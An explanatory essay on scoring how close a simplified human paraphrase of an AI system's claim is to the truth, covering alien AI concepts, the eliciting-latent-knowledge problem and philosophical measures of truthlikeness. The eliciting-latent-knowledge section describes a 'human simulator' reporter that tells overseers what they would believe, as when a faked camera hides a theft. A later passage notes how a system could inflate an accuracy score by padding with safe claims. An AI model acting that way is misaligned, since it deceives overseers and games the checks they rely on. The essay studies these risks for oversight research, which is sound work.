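# How close to the truth is a simplified human version of an AI system's claim?

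## The problem of judging a claim from a simplified version of it

An AI system may represent something about the world that no human sentence expresses exactly. People who rely on the system then have only a simplified version in their own words, and whoever oversees the system has to judge how close that version is to the truth. Suppose a system forecasts the weather for a harbour by modelling the whole atmosphere in its own terms. The people at the harbour have only three pairs of words for the weather: hot or cold, rainy or dry, windy or still. Tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. A sailor must decide tonight whether to go out, and has only a sentence in those words to go on.

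The *source claim* is what the system asserts or represents in its own terms. The *paraphrase* is the human sentence that people use in its place. A paraphrase is *lossy* if nobody could recover the full source claim from it. Even "hot, rainy and windy" is lossy, because it fits many different states of the atmosphere, some with a stiff breeze and some with a gale. "Hot and rainy" loses more because it leaves out the wind. "Hot, rainy and still" gets the wind wrong, which may be the only part that matters to a sailor.

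The system in this example is right about the weather. Real systems make mistakes, and a faithful paraphrase of a mistaken claim can be far from the truth. But even when the system is right, it is hard for the sailor to judge its claim from a simplified version.

### Why a claim may have no exact human wording

People who speak two languages know a mild form of this problem. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on how people and machines might understand each other, the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", which means something more than liking and less than love, never romantic, that grows only with time. The nearest English word, "affection", misses most of this. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) adds the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warmth and cosiness that people feel in company. In both cases, a few sentences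 of explanation recover much of what a single word leaves out, so how much is lost depends partly on how long a paraphrase people will accept.

Kim pictures the concepts of humans and machines as two overlapping circles and suspects that the part outside the human circle is large, because machines don't share even basic things with us, such as having families or wanting to survive. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives more specific reasons. Things can be sorted in many ways, and the way a creature settles on depends on its needs and how its mind works. Some unfamiliar concepts may also predict better than ours. And if the basic structure of the world is strange, a system will move further from human ways of thinking as its model of the world becomes more accurate. The essay does not expect unfamiliar concepts everywhere. There may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by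 the features people already use, but human concepts in fundamental physics have changed completely since the ancient Greeks. On this view, the system probably shares our concept of "hot", but is less likely to share our concepts when it works out tomorrow's wind.

These arguments are theoretical, but researchers have also looked inside some real systems. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network with good accuracy, although it never saw a human game. Its concepts therefore partly overlap with ours. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans lack. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those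 it rejected. They kept only patterns that another program could learn and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. They then showed four top grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. Afterward, all four found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than they had before.

In one case AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for pieces worth six, with no immediate gain. The grandmasters could follow the idea in hindsight, but Kim, who worked on the study, reported that there were concepts none of the four picked up. A before-and-after test with four players cannot establish how much of the gap teaching could close. How the grandmasters learned is still informative, because they had no verbal explanation and worked out the ideas from the moves they saw. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid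 the need for new language.

GraphCast, another DeepMind system, forecasts global weather from recent states of the atmosphere. Its output is a grid of ordinary weather quantities, which need no translation, but its internal states do. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers as combinations of a few components from a large learned set. Some components matched things that meteorologists have names for, such as tropical cyclones and the extent of sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as data. Others were harder to interpret, and some merely followed the model's own computational grid. The component that best matched cyclones scored 0.48 against maps on which people had marked them, where 1 would be a perfect match. No single neuron scored above 0.01, but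 the component is still far from equivalent to the word "cyclone".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, followed 205 cyclones through the same model. No cyclone property had a component to itself. By their measure, a cyclone's position was spread across about 18 components, the shape of its pressure field across about 60 and its intensity across about 700. In the deeper layers of the network, the component that best matched a cyclone's present position matched its position six hours later even better. Some of these results may come from the autoencoders rather than from GraphCast, because autoencoders trained separately on the same network find different components. But the overall pattern appeared in every autoencoder that Liu and colleagues trained.

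Some superhuman results can be judged without a paraphrase. In July 2026, work with the AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives the map in three lines along with a very quick check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

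### How the worry arose in alignment research

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They say that many others had raised similar problems over the previous ten years. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI is a predictor, which predicts what a plan will lead to and what the camera will show. Under some plans, the diamond is stolen but the camera still shows it. The predictor must somehow represent the theft, or it could not predict the faked picture so well. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

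Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms and answers from that. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases, but different answers when people would be fooled.

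In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the example of an AI that reports the weather to a sailor, and in one case the wind gauge at its station has jammed at "no wind". If the system's own model of the atmosphere correctly predicted wind, a direct translator would tell the sailor "windy", but a human simulator would still say "still", because a person reading the gauge would expect a still day.

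Friedl and colleagues prove that training cannot rule out the bad reporter if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and does not favour any fully capable system over another. This holds even if the feedback is never wrong during training, as long as the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside it, which is a weak condition. The theorem does not show how often such training would produce the bad reporter.

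Even if training goes well and the harbour gets its direct translator, the sailor still gets a lossy paraphrase. Christiano and colleagues give an example of this, although they use it for another purpose. Their predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while the human has a short list of places where the diamond might be, such as "inside the vault" or "out of the country". An honest reporter checks which item on the list the coordinates fall under, so it reports "out of the country" whether the diamond is in Lisbon or Lima. This is the easy case, because each human term corresponds neatly to some set of facts in the system's terms. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the system's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like concepts to us at all.

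Neither work assesses how good a lossy answer is. Christiano and colleagues consider only answers that are unambiguously wrong and set borderline ones aside. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability, which assumes that the system and the people asking have the same list of variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be. An older literature in the philosophy of science is a better guide for an overseer who needs to know which of the available sentences is closest to the truth when none is exactly right.

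### Being nearly true and being near the whole truth

The solar system has eight planets. Saying it has nine is wrong, but much closer to the truth than saying it has nine billion. True answers differ too, since "between seven and nine" is more informative than "zero or more", which would be true of any number of planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) starts from these comparisons and then suggests that a false statement can be closer to the whole truth than a true one. For example, the false statement that there are nine planets is arguably closer than the true statement that the number is either less than or greater than nine, which rules out only one number and still allows nine billion.

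Physicists once thought atoms were fundamental, and later that atoms were made of three fundamental particles: protons, neutrons and electrons. Both views are false, but the later one was an improvement if current particle physics is roughly right. It was arguably also an improvement on the trivially true statement that electrons either are fundamental or are not.

These judgements use two different standards. *Approximate truth* is a statement's closeness to being true, regardless of how informative it is. By that standard, every true statement gets the highest score, including "zero or more". *Truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the complete and correct answer to a question, so it depends on both how accurate and how informative the statement is.

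| Statement about the number of planets | Close to being true? | Close to the whole truth? | Probability, for someone who knows there are eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Yes, it is true | It is the whole truth | 1 |
| Between seven and nine | Yes, it is true | Fairly close | 1 |
| Zero or more | Yes, it is true | Hardly at all | 1 |
| Nine | Nearly | Close | 0 |
| Nine billion | No | No | 0 |

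The philosopher Pavel Tichý used the same weather words, hot, rainy and windy, in 1974 to test definitions of truthlikeness. If the day will be all three, "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", and "cold, dry and still" is the furthest from it. "Hot, rainy and windy" is the whole truth only in the harbour's vocabulary, and with a richer vocabulary the whole truth would need a fuller description.

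The table includes the last column because people often mistake probability for closeness to the truth. Probability measures how likely a statement is to be true on the evidence. "Zero or more" is certain but nearly worthless as an answer. "Seven" has no chance of being true for anyone who knows the right number, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out that no false answer is closer to the truth. Raising one measure often lowers the other. "Hot" is at least as probable as "hot and rainy" whatever the evidence, because it claims less, so a forecaster can always gain confidence by dropping words. If the system gives a paraphrase a probability of 95 per cent, the sailor learns how likely the paraphrase is to be true, but not how much of the truth about the weather it contains.

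Closeness to the truth can also be confused with the degree of truth that some philosophers assign to vague statements. On their view, "Alan is tall" is more or less true depending on Alan's height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* compares "Alan is tall" with "Alan is exactly 178 centimetres tall". If Alan is exactly 179 centimetres tall, the second statement is plainly false but very close to the truth. The first has a higher degree of truth but tells us much less about Alan. The harbour's words are vague in the same way, since nobody has said at what temperature a day becomes hot. Even if the harbour fixed a sharp threshold for each word, the paraphrase would still lose information because the words are coarse.

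### Saying less and saying something false

A paraphrase can lose part of the source claim by omitting it or by getting it wrong. If the source claim is that the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and this is true, then the paraphrase "hot and rainy" omits the wind. The paraphrase is still true, so its approximate truth is perfect and only its truthlikeness suffers. "Hot, rainy and still" covers all three conditions but is wrong about the wind, so it falls short by both standards. "Hot and still" omits the rain and is also wrong about the wind.

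People can often avoid saying something false by saying less. The false claim that there are nine planets becomes true if the speaker widens it to "between seven and nine", and a forecaster who is unsure of the wind can stop at "hot and rainy". But the listener then gets less information, and isn't always better off. A sailor who hears nothing about the wind still has to decide whether to go out, and will probably assume something about it.

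With a real system, it may be hard to tell which kind of loss has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds one of the GraphCast components that fit a cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its current position, and labels it "cyclone here". The label may well be wrong about the timing if it means "here now", while "here at some point in the next few hours" is more likely to be true but less specific. The engineer could easily confuse the two meanings because the same label fits both.

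An overseer who has to judge a paraphrase needs some way of scoring its closeness to the truth, or "nearly true" is only an impression. Karl Popper proposed the first definition in the 1960s, and it failed. Later definitions work better, but they count agreements and errors in a particular vocabulary, so the overseer has to choose that vocabulary with care. The overseer must also decide which deliberate simplifications, such as rounding a number or ignoring friction, are harmless. All this is easiest when someone can state the truth and compare the paraphrase with it. Nobody can do that when the source claim has no human wording, so the overseer has to estimate closeness from evidence. Even a paraphrase with an excellent score may lead a sailor to set out in a gale, so the overseer also has to check what people will infer from it, what they will do, and whether someone chose it to mislead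 them.

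## Scoring a paraphrase by what follows from it

One way to score a paraphrase is to list everything that follows from it, and give a higher score for more true items and fewer false ones. For example, a sailor who believes the weather is "hot, rainy and still" must also accept "hot", "rainy" and "hot and rainy", which are true, and "still" and "rainy and still", which are false.

The philosopher Karl Popper built the first definition of truthlikeness on this idea. He thought that scientific theories are very likely to be false and that scientists learn by refuting them. But replacing one false theory with another is progress only if the new one is closer to the truth, so Popper needed a way to rank false theories. An overseer likewise needs a way to rank paraphrases when all the available ones are strictly false.

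### Popper's definition

One statement implies another if the second is true in every state in which the first is true. Popper sorted everything that a theory implies into two sets. The theory's *truth content* is the set of true statements it implies, and its *falsity content* is the set of false ones. Popper had scientific theories in mind, but the definition applies to any statement, even a one-word forecast. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper counted theory B as closer to the truth than theory A if all of the following hold:

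- B implies every truth that A implies.
- A implies every falsehood that B implies.
- Either B implies some truth that A does not, or A implies some falsehood that B does not.

Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, give the same definition in symbols. Cn_T(A) is the truth content of A, and Cn_F(A) is its falsity content. B is at least as close to the truth as A when Cn_T(B) ⊇ Cn_T(A) and Cn_F(B) ⊆ Cn_F(A), and closer if at least one of these inclusions is strict.

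The definition works well for true statements. "Hot and rainy" implies everything that "hot" implies and more, so it is closer to the truth. "Hot, rainy and windy" ranks highest, and "hot or cold", which is true whatever the weather, ranks lowest.

### Why it cannot rank false theories

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, also cites a 1974 paper by Harris and notes that Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 but hadn't published it.

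For the proof, suppose B is false and someone proposes it as an improvement on A. Since B is false, it implies at least one falsehood. To improve on A, B must imply a truth that A doesn't, or avoid implying a falsehood that A does.

Suppose B implies a truth t that A does not. Take any falsehood f that B implies. B then also implies "t and f", which is false because f is false. Popper's definition counts B as closer to the truth than A only if A implies every falsehood that B implies. But A does not imply "t and f", because it would then also imply t. So B does not count as closer.

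Now suppose A implies a falsehood f that B does not. Take any falsehood g that B still implies. In standard logic, "if g then f" is false only when g is true and f is false, so here it is true because g is false. A implies this conditional because A implies f. B cannot imply it, because the conditional and g together would give f. B has therefore lost a truth along with the falsehood. Popper's definition requires B to imply every truth that A implies, so again B does not count as closer.

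Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, compare the situation that Popper described to one of Escher's impossible drawings.

The harbour's forecasts show how odd the result is. The better forecast, "cold, rainy and windy", contains one mistake, and the worse one, "cold, dry and still", contains three. The better forecast implies the truth "rainy" and avoids the falsehood "dry". But it also implies the falsehood "cold and rainy", which the worse forecast does not. And it does not imply "if it is cold, it is dry", which follows from the worse forecast and counts as true only because the day will not be cold. On Popper's definition, these two trivial differences are enough to stop the better forecast from ranking higher.

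Counting the consequences instead of comparing the sets doesn't help either. The harbour's three pairs of words can express 256 statements that differ in which states they allow. "Cold, rainy and windy" implies 128 of them, of which 64 are true and 64 false, and so does "cold, dry and still". Every false statement in this vocabulary implies equally many truths and falsehoods, so subtracting one count from the other always gives zero. The counts are equal because each false consequence pairs with a true one, formed by adding "or it is hot, rainy and windy".

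The proof does not assume that A is false, so it also rules out ranking a false theory above a true one, however uninformative the true one is. An overseer who used Popper's definition could not prefer "hot, rainy and still" to "cold, dry and still", or even to "hot or cold". No false paraphrase would be better than another, or better than saying nothing. If most human versions of an AI system's claim are strictly false, the definition gives the overseer almost no guidance.

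According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that verisimilitude did not need a precise definition. That answer will disappoint anyone who has to choose between two false forecasts.

### Counting only the truths

Popper was also tempted by a simpler rule that compares only truth content. Under this rule, B is closer to the truth than A if B implies every truth that A implies and at least one more. The rule does rank some false statements above others, but for a bad reason. Adding any claim that a false statement does not already imply, even a false claim, makes the statement logically stronger and so increases its truth content.

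Suppose a forecaster wrongly predicts "cold" and then adds "and dry", which is also wrong. The day will be windy, so "dry or windy" is true. "Cold" does not imply "dry or windy", but "cold and dry" does, so the second mistake gives the forecast a true consequence it lacked before. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of scoring puts "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the *child's play objection*, because the scoring rule would make improving a false theory child's play. The rule would be dangerous for overseeing an AI system, because a system with one false claim on record could raise its score by making more claims of any kind.

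The problem extends beyond this rule. Popper's proposals belong to what philosophers call the *content approach*, in which a statement's truthlikeness depends only on whether it is true and how much it says. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and say about equally much, so any such score must treat them alike. Any such score must also count added content as making a false statement either better or worse, although it can do either. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a forecaster who has said only "still" gets closer to the truth by expanding it to "hot, rainy and still", and further away by expanding it to "cold, dry and still".

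### Counting only the consequences that matter

Schurz (2021), in *Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta-inductive probability optimization*, traces the failure of Popper's definition to two kinds of redundant consequence. The first is a conjunction of consequences already listed. Someone checking a forecast would not count "cold and rainy" as a third finding after "rainy" and "cold". The second is a consequence already listed with an arbitrary "or" clause attached. In Schurz's example, Newton's physics implies the truth that the planets move in ellipses and the falsehood that the sun is the centre of the universe. The conjunction of the two should not count as a further falsehood, and "the planets move in ellipses or the moon is made of green cheese" should not count as a further truth.

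The proof by Tichý and Miller works only if both kinds of padding count. "T and f" repeats two things that B already implies. "If g then f" means the same as "f, or not g", so it only weakens f.

Schurz and Paul Weingartner therefore keep Popper's comparison but apply it only to *relevant* consequences, which Schurz now calls content elements. In a simple vocabulary like the harbour's, these are basic claims, such as "hot", or basic claims joined by "or". A consequence is irrelevant if part of it could be replaced with any other claim and the result would still follow. "Dry" implies "dry or cold", but "cold" could be replaced with "windy" or anything else, so "dry or cold" is irrelevant. If the forecast itself is "hot or rainy", replacing "rainy" with "windy" gives a claim that doesn't follow from the forecast, so "hot or rainy" stays. In simple vocabularies, the relevant consequences together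 are equivalent to the original statement, so splitting a forecast this way loses none of its content.

Suppose the day will be hot and rainy, and take three false forecasts: "hot and dry", "dry", and "cold and dry". The relevant consequences of "hot and dry" are the truth "hot" and the falsehood "dry". "Dry" has only the falsehood "dry", and "cold and dry" has the falsehoods "cold" and "dry". "Hot and dry" therefore beats "dry", because it has one more truth and the same falsehood. "Dry" beats "cold and dry", because it has one fewer falsehood and no fewer truths. Most people would rank the forecasts this way, but Popper's definition cannot produce this ranking.

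The comparison still leaves many pairs unranked. "Rainy and windy" contains two truths and "hot" contains one, but neither set of truths includes the other. Cevolani and Festa rank such pairs with a score from their earlier work with Vincenzo Crupi. The score is the number of true basic claims a statement implies, minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of basic terms. "Rainy and windy" scores 2/3 and "hot" scores 1/3. The whole truth scores 1 and "cold, dry and still" scores −1. Their general formula also multiplies the number of false claims by a chosen weight, so an overseer who thinks errors are worse than omissions can penalize errors more. With equal weights, "hot" and "hot, rainy and still" tie at 1/3. If a false claim counts double, the second scores zero.

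This count can't distinguish between statements that imply no basic claim outright, because it gives them all zero. "Hot or rainy" is true and mildly informative. "Cold, dry or still", meaning that at least one of the three holds, is false and allows every state except the actual one. Both score zero, the same as "hot or cold".

Cevolani and Festa fix this by giving credit for *partial* consequences, which a statement makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. The harbour's vocabulary allows eight states, and half of them are hot. "Hot or rainy" is true in six states, four of which are hot, so accepting it raises the share of hot states from 1/2 to 2/3. They double this increase of 1/6 so that a full consequence scores 1, which gives "hot" a score of 1/3. "Rainy" also gets 1/3, and "windy" gets 0 because the share of windy states stays the same. The average of the three, about 0.22, is the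 score for "hot or rainy". "Cold, dry or still" gets about −0.14 by the same method. For a plain list of basic claims, the new score is the same as the old count.

However, this repair can score a weaker true statement above a stronger one. "Hot or dry" scores zero, because its leanings towards "hot" and "dry" cancel out, while the weaker "hot or dry or windy" scores about 0.05. Popper held that the stronger of two true statements is always closer to the truth. The score that Schurz and Weingartner prefer fits this view, giving 1/6 to "hot or dry" and 1/9 to the weaker statement. Intuitions differ on whether Popper's view is right. Schurz reports Cevolani and Festa's example about the number of planets, in which "eight, seven or one" seems closer to the truth than "eight or one", because seven is close to the true number, eight. An overseer can often avoid this dispute, because most definitions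 agree about plain lists of claims and differ mainly over statements with "or" and "if".

### Where the repair runs into difficulty

The harbour's vocabulary cannot express "every", "some" or wind speed in knots, all of which a serious forecast needs. Schurz's 2021 paper extends the method to languages that can express them. "Every day this week will be windy" divides into the general claim itself, a claim about each of the seven named days, and the claim that some day will be windy. If all of these are true, the forecast earns nine points before any rescaling. "Monday will be windy" earns two, one for Monday and one for the claim that some day will be windy.

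But this scoring assumes that the language has finitely many names, and Schurz admits that scientific theories often cover infinitely many things. A claim about every point in the atmosphere is an example. Nor has anyone proved, without using a stronger logic, that splitting a statement preserves all its content in these richer languages. The method is therefore most secure for vocabularies like the harbour's and less secure for the source claim itself.

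Numerical claims add another complication, because a forecast of 20 knots is almost certain to be false at some decimal place. Schurz gives such a claim partial credit, from 1 for an exact answer through 0 for one no better than a random guess. This can give more sensible results than simply comparing numbers. Suppose the temperature will climb steadily all day. One forecast predicts exactly the right rate but starts several degrees too high. Another fluctuates around the true temperature, always staying close to it. The second is numerically closer, and some critics argue from cases like this that numerical closeness is a poor guide to truthlikeness. Schurz answers that "the temperature will climb steadily at this rate" is a true consequence of the first forecast, and the second earns no credit for it.

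The comparison of relevant consequences also shares a fault with Popper's account. It can never rank a falsehood above a truth, because a false statement always has some false relevant consequence and a true statement has none. "Hot, rainy and still" therefore ranks no higher than "hot or cold", although it gets two things out of three right. Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds for possible-world-accounts but not for consequence-accounts*, propose a numerical score that agrees with their comparison wherever the comparison ranks two statements. Such a score can weigh truths against falsehoods. Cevolani and Festa's score also does this, giving "hot, rainy and still" 1/3 and "hot or cold" zero. But someone has to choose the weights, and Schurz concedes that numerical scores rest on more arbitrary conventions than comparisons do.

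The hardest choice to justify is which consequences count as relevant. Any rule should at least let people rebuild the original statement from its relevant consequences, and several plausible rules fail this test. For example, if only basic claims count, neither "hot or rainy" nor "cold or dry" has any relevant consequences, so the rule does not distinguish them. In *Verisimilitude and content*, Gemes (2007) argues that Popper's mistake was to define content by consequences, and offers a different account of the parts of a theory. Schurz replies that Gemes's parts are less fine-grained than his own.

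Combining approaches does not solve the problem either. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proves that Popper's defect returns if a definition meets both the demands of the consequence approach and strong requirements about the likeness between states. Every rule of relevance also depends on the language. "Hot" counts as one basic claim because the harbour's vocabulary has a word for it, and the same forecast would divide differently in another vocabulary.

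### What a count of correct claims misses

People who check a long text for accuracy often use an informal version of this method. They split the text into short claims, check each one, and report the share that are correct. They can do the same with an AI system's explanation. This is practical and resembles Cevolani and Festa's count of basic claims, but the share of correct claims is a different quantity.

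| Forecast | True claims | False claims | Share correct | True minus false, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 3 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Hot and rainy | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2/3 |
| Hot | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1/3 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1/3 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1/3 |
| Hot and dry | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 0% | −1/3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 0 | 3 | 0% | −1 |

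The share correct gives "hot" the same perfect mark as the whole truth because it ignores what a forecast leaves out. It is therefore closer to a measure of approximate truth than of truthlikeness. It also gives the same zero to a forecast whose only claim is wrong and to one that makes three wrong claims. Dividing by the number of basic terms fixes both problems, but only if the checker knows in advance what a complete answer would cover. This is easy to know with three pairs of words, but much harder when the source claim has no human wording.

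The share of correct claims is also easy to inflate. "Hot, rainy and still" has two correct claims out of three. If the writer adds seven safe remarks, such as that the sea is salty and that the sun will rise in the east, the mark rises to 90 per cent, although the forecast is no better about the weather. Repeating a correct claim also raises the mark, because a careless checker will count "it will be hot" and "temperatures will be high" as two claims. Schurz's ban on redundant consequences would remove the repetitions, but not the remarks about the sea and the sun, which are new and true. To exclude those, the checker has to decide which question the text is supposed to answer.

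Splitting a text into separate claims can also lose its meaning. A forecaster who says "If the wind turns north, the harbour mouth will be dangerous" claims neither that the wind will turn north nor that the harbour mouth will be dangerous. A checker who splits the sentence into those two claims is marking things the forecaster never said, and one who discards it as too complex loses the warning. "The ferry will stop because of the wind" may be split into the claims that the ferry will stop and that it will be windy, and both can be correct even if the real cause is a strike.

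Even a careful count treats all claims as equally important. "Hot, rainy and still" and "cold, rainy and windy" tie on both measures in the table, each with two claims right and one wrong. But a sailor who is misinformed about the wind could lose the boat, which is far worse than the missing coat that might follow from a wrong temperature. A checker can give the wind more weight, but the reason to do so comes from the sailor's plans, not from the list of consequences.

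Counting each claim as right or wrong also leaves out the size of the error. If the wind will blow at 30 knots, forecasts of 29 knots and 2 knots both score zero.

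## Scoring a paraphrase by its distance from the facts

If the wind will blow at 30 knots, a forecast of 29 is better than a forecast of 2, because a day with 29 knots of wind is more like the actual day. Another way to score a paraphrase, which philosophers call the *likeness approach*, builds on this idea. The scorer lists the states in which the paraphrase would be true, measures how far each one is from the actual state, and combines the distances into one number. Pavel Tichý proposed this in 1974, in the paper where he refuted Popper's definition, and the philosopher Risto Hilpinen developed the idea independently in 1976.

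The harbour's three pairs of words can describe eight states. The distance between two states is the number of pairs on which they differ, so a state's distance from the actual weather is the number of its words that are wrong.

| State | Words wrong | Distance from the actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | None | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | Still | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | Dry | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | Cold | 1 |
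| Hot, dry, still | Dry, still | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, still | Cold, still | 2 |
| Cold, dry, windy | Cold, dry | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | All three | 3 |

"Hot and rainy" allows two of these states, one windy and one still. "Hot" allows four, and "hot or rainy" allows all except the two that are cold and dry. "Hot, rainy and still" allows only one state, which is not the actual one.

Like the counts in the previous section, this score gives every mistake the same weight and depends on which words the harbour happens to have. David Miller's well-known objection to the whole approach is based on this dependence on words.

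Quantities need their own measure of distance from the truth, and subtraction is not always the right one. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, gives the example of someone who received 8 dollars. The answers "16" and "4" are off by 8 and 4 dollars, but they may be equally close to the truth, since one doubles the right number and the other halves it. In another example, a house contains 90 legs, all belonging to able-bodied people. "94" seems a better answer than "91", because able-bodied people cannot have an odd number of legs in total.

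### The nearest and furthest states

Hilpinen compared statements on two factors. The *truth factor* is the distance from the facts to the nearest state the statement allows, which is zero for every true statement. The *content factor* is the distance from the facts to the furthest state it allows, which shrinks as the statement rules out remote states. One statement is closer to the truth than another if neither distance is larger and at least one is smaller.

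The nearest state that "hot and rainy" allows is at distance 0, and the furthest is at distance 1. The forecast therefore ranks above "hot", whose distances are 0 and 2, and "hot, rainy and still", whose distances are both 1. Hilpinen's rule can also rank false forecasts against each other, which Popper's could not. For example, "cold, rainy and windy", with both distances at 1, ranks above "cold, dry and still", with both at 3.

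But the rule leaves many pairs unranked. "Hot" does better than "hot, rainy and still" on the nearest state and worse on the furthest, so neither counts as closer. "Hot" also ties with "hot or rainy", although it is more informative, because the rule uses only the nearest and furthest states. No false statement can beat a true one, because the nearest state that a false statement allows is never at distance zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this means that Newton's physics counts as no closer to the truth than a statement that is true whatever happens.

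### Three numerical scores

Numbers make every pair comparable. The three best-known scores all measure distance, so lower is better:

- The *nearest–furthest score* is the average of Hilpinen's two distances. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed it in 1977.
- The *average score*, due to Tichý and Graham Oddie, is the average distance of all the states that the statement allows.
- The *min-sum score*, which Niiniluoto later preferred, combines the nearest distance with the sum of all the distances. In its simplest version, it is the average of the two.

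For "hot", the distances are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average of the nearest and furthest is 1, as is the average of all four. The min-sum score is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

| Forecast | True? | Distances of allowed states | Nearest–furthest | Average | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hot or rainy | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 3.5 |
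| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints average distances of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but its own distances give averages of 1.0 and 2.0. An average of 1.3 would place the true claim "hot" farther from the truth than the false claim "hot, rainy and still", but the two tie at 1.0.

The nearest–furthest score is the crudest of the three because it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose one forecaster says that at most one of the words "hot", "rainy" and "windy" is wrong, or all three are. Another says that none is wrong, or at least two are. Both forecasts allow the actual state, three others, and "cold, dry and still", so both score 1.5. The three other states contain one mistake each in the first forecast and two each in the second. The average score reflects this difference, giving the first forecast 1.2 and the second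 1.8, and min-sum also separates them.

A quick way to calculate the average score for a plain list of claims is to count one for each wrong word and a half for each missing word. A missing word counts as half a mistake because half of the allowed states differ from the truth on that word. "Hot" leaves out two words, so it scores 1, while "cold" leaves out two and gets one wrong, so it scores 2. The nearest–furthest score is always the same as the average score for such lists.

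The average score is equivalent to the consequence count from the previous section. Cevolani and Festa prove that their score for partial consequences always ranks statements in the same order as the average. In the harbour's vocabulary, their score equals 1 minus two-thirds of the average distance. "Hot or rainy", for example, gets 1 − (2/3 × 7/6), or about 0.22, the same as before. The two agree because counting the mistakes in each state and averaging them gives the same total as taking each word in turn and adding up the shares of states that get it wrong. Cevolani and Festa found the result surprising because the two scores came from rival ideas of what truthlikeness is.

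### A vague truth or a precise near miss

Suppose an overseer can tell the sailor only "hot", which is true, or "hot, rainy and still", which is false. Which forecast counts as closer to the truth depends on the score used. The two tie on the nearest–furthest and average scores, but the false forecast is closer on min-sum, scoring 1 against 2 for "hot". If the true forecast is the vaguer "hot or rainy", the false one is also closer on the average score.

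In extreme cases, most people would say a slightly wrong claim is closer to the truth than a vague true one. Mărginean suggests that if Bob is 1.75 metres tall, an estimate of 1.751 metres may be closer to the truth than "between 0 and 1,000 metres". The harbour example is harder to judge, because one wrong word out of three is much worse than an error of one millimetre.

The simple min-sum score favours precision too much in such cases. It gives "cold, dry and still" a 3 and the true "hot or rainy" a 3.5, so the worst possible forecast beats a true one just because it is more specific. The sum dominates the score because it can reach 12 in this vocabulary, while the nearest distance can only reach 3.

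Niiniluoto's full formula corrects for this. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives it as:

distance from the truth = γ × (nearest distance) + γ′ × (sum of distances)

The nearest distance is divided by the greatest possible distance, and the sum is divided by the sum for all states. The scorer chooses the weights γ and γ′. If both are one half, "hot" scores 0.17 and "hot, rainy and still" scores 0.21, so the true forecast now counts as closer to the truth.

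The false forecast beats "hot" only if γ is less than three-quarters of γ′. Someone might also want "cold, dry and still" to rank below every other statement, since it is wrong about everything. That requires γ to be more than one and a half times γ′, so no choice of weights gives both results. Niiniluoto (2003), in *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness*, accepts Sjoerd Zwart's observation that the measure can order statements either by content or by likeness.

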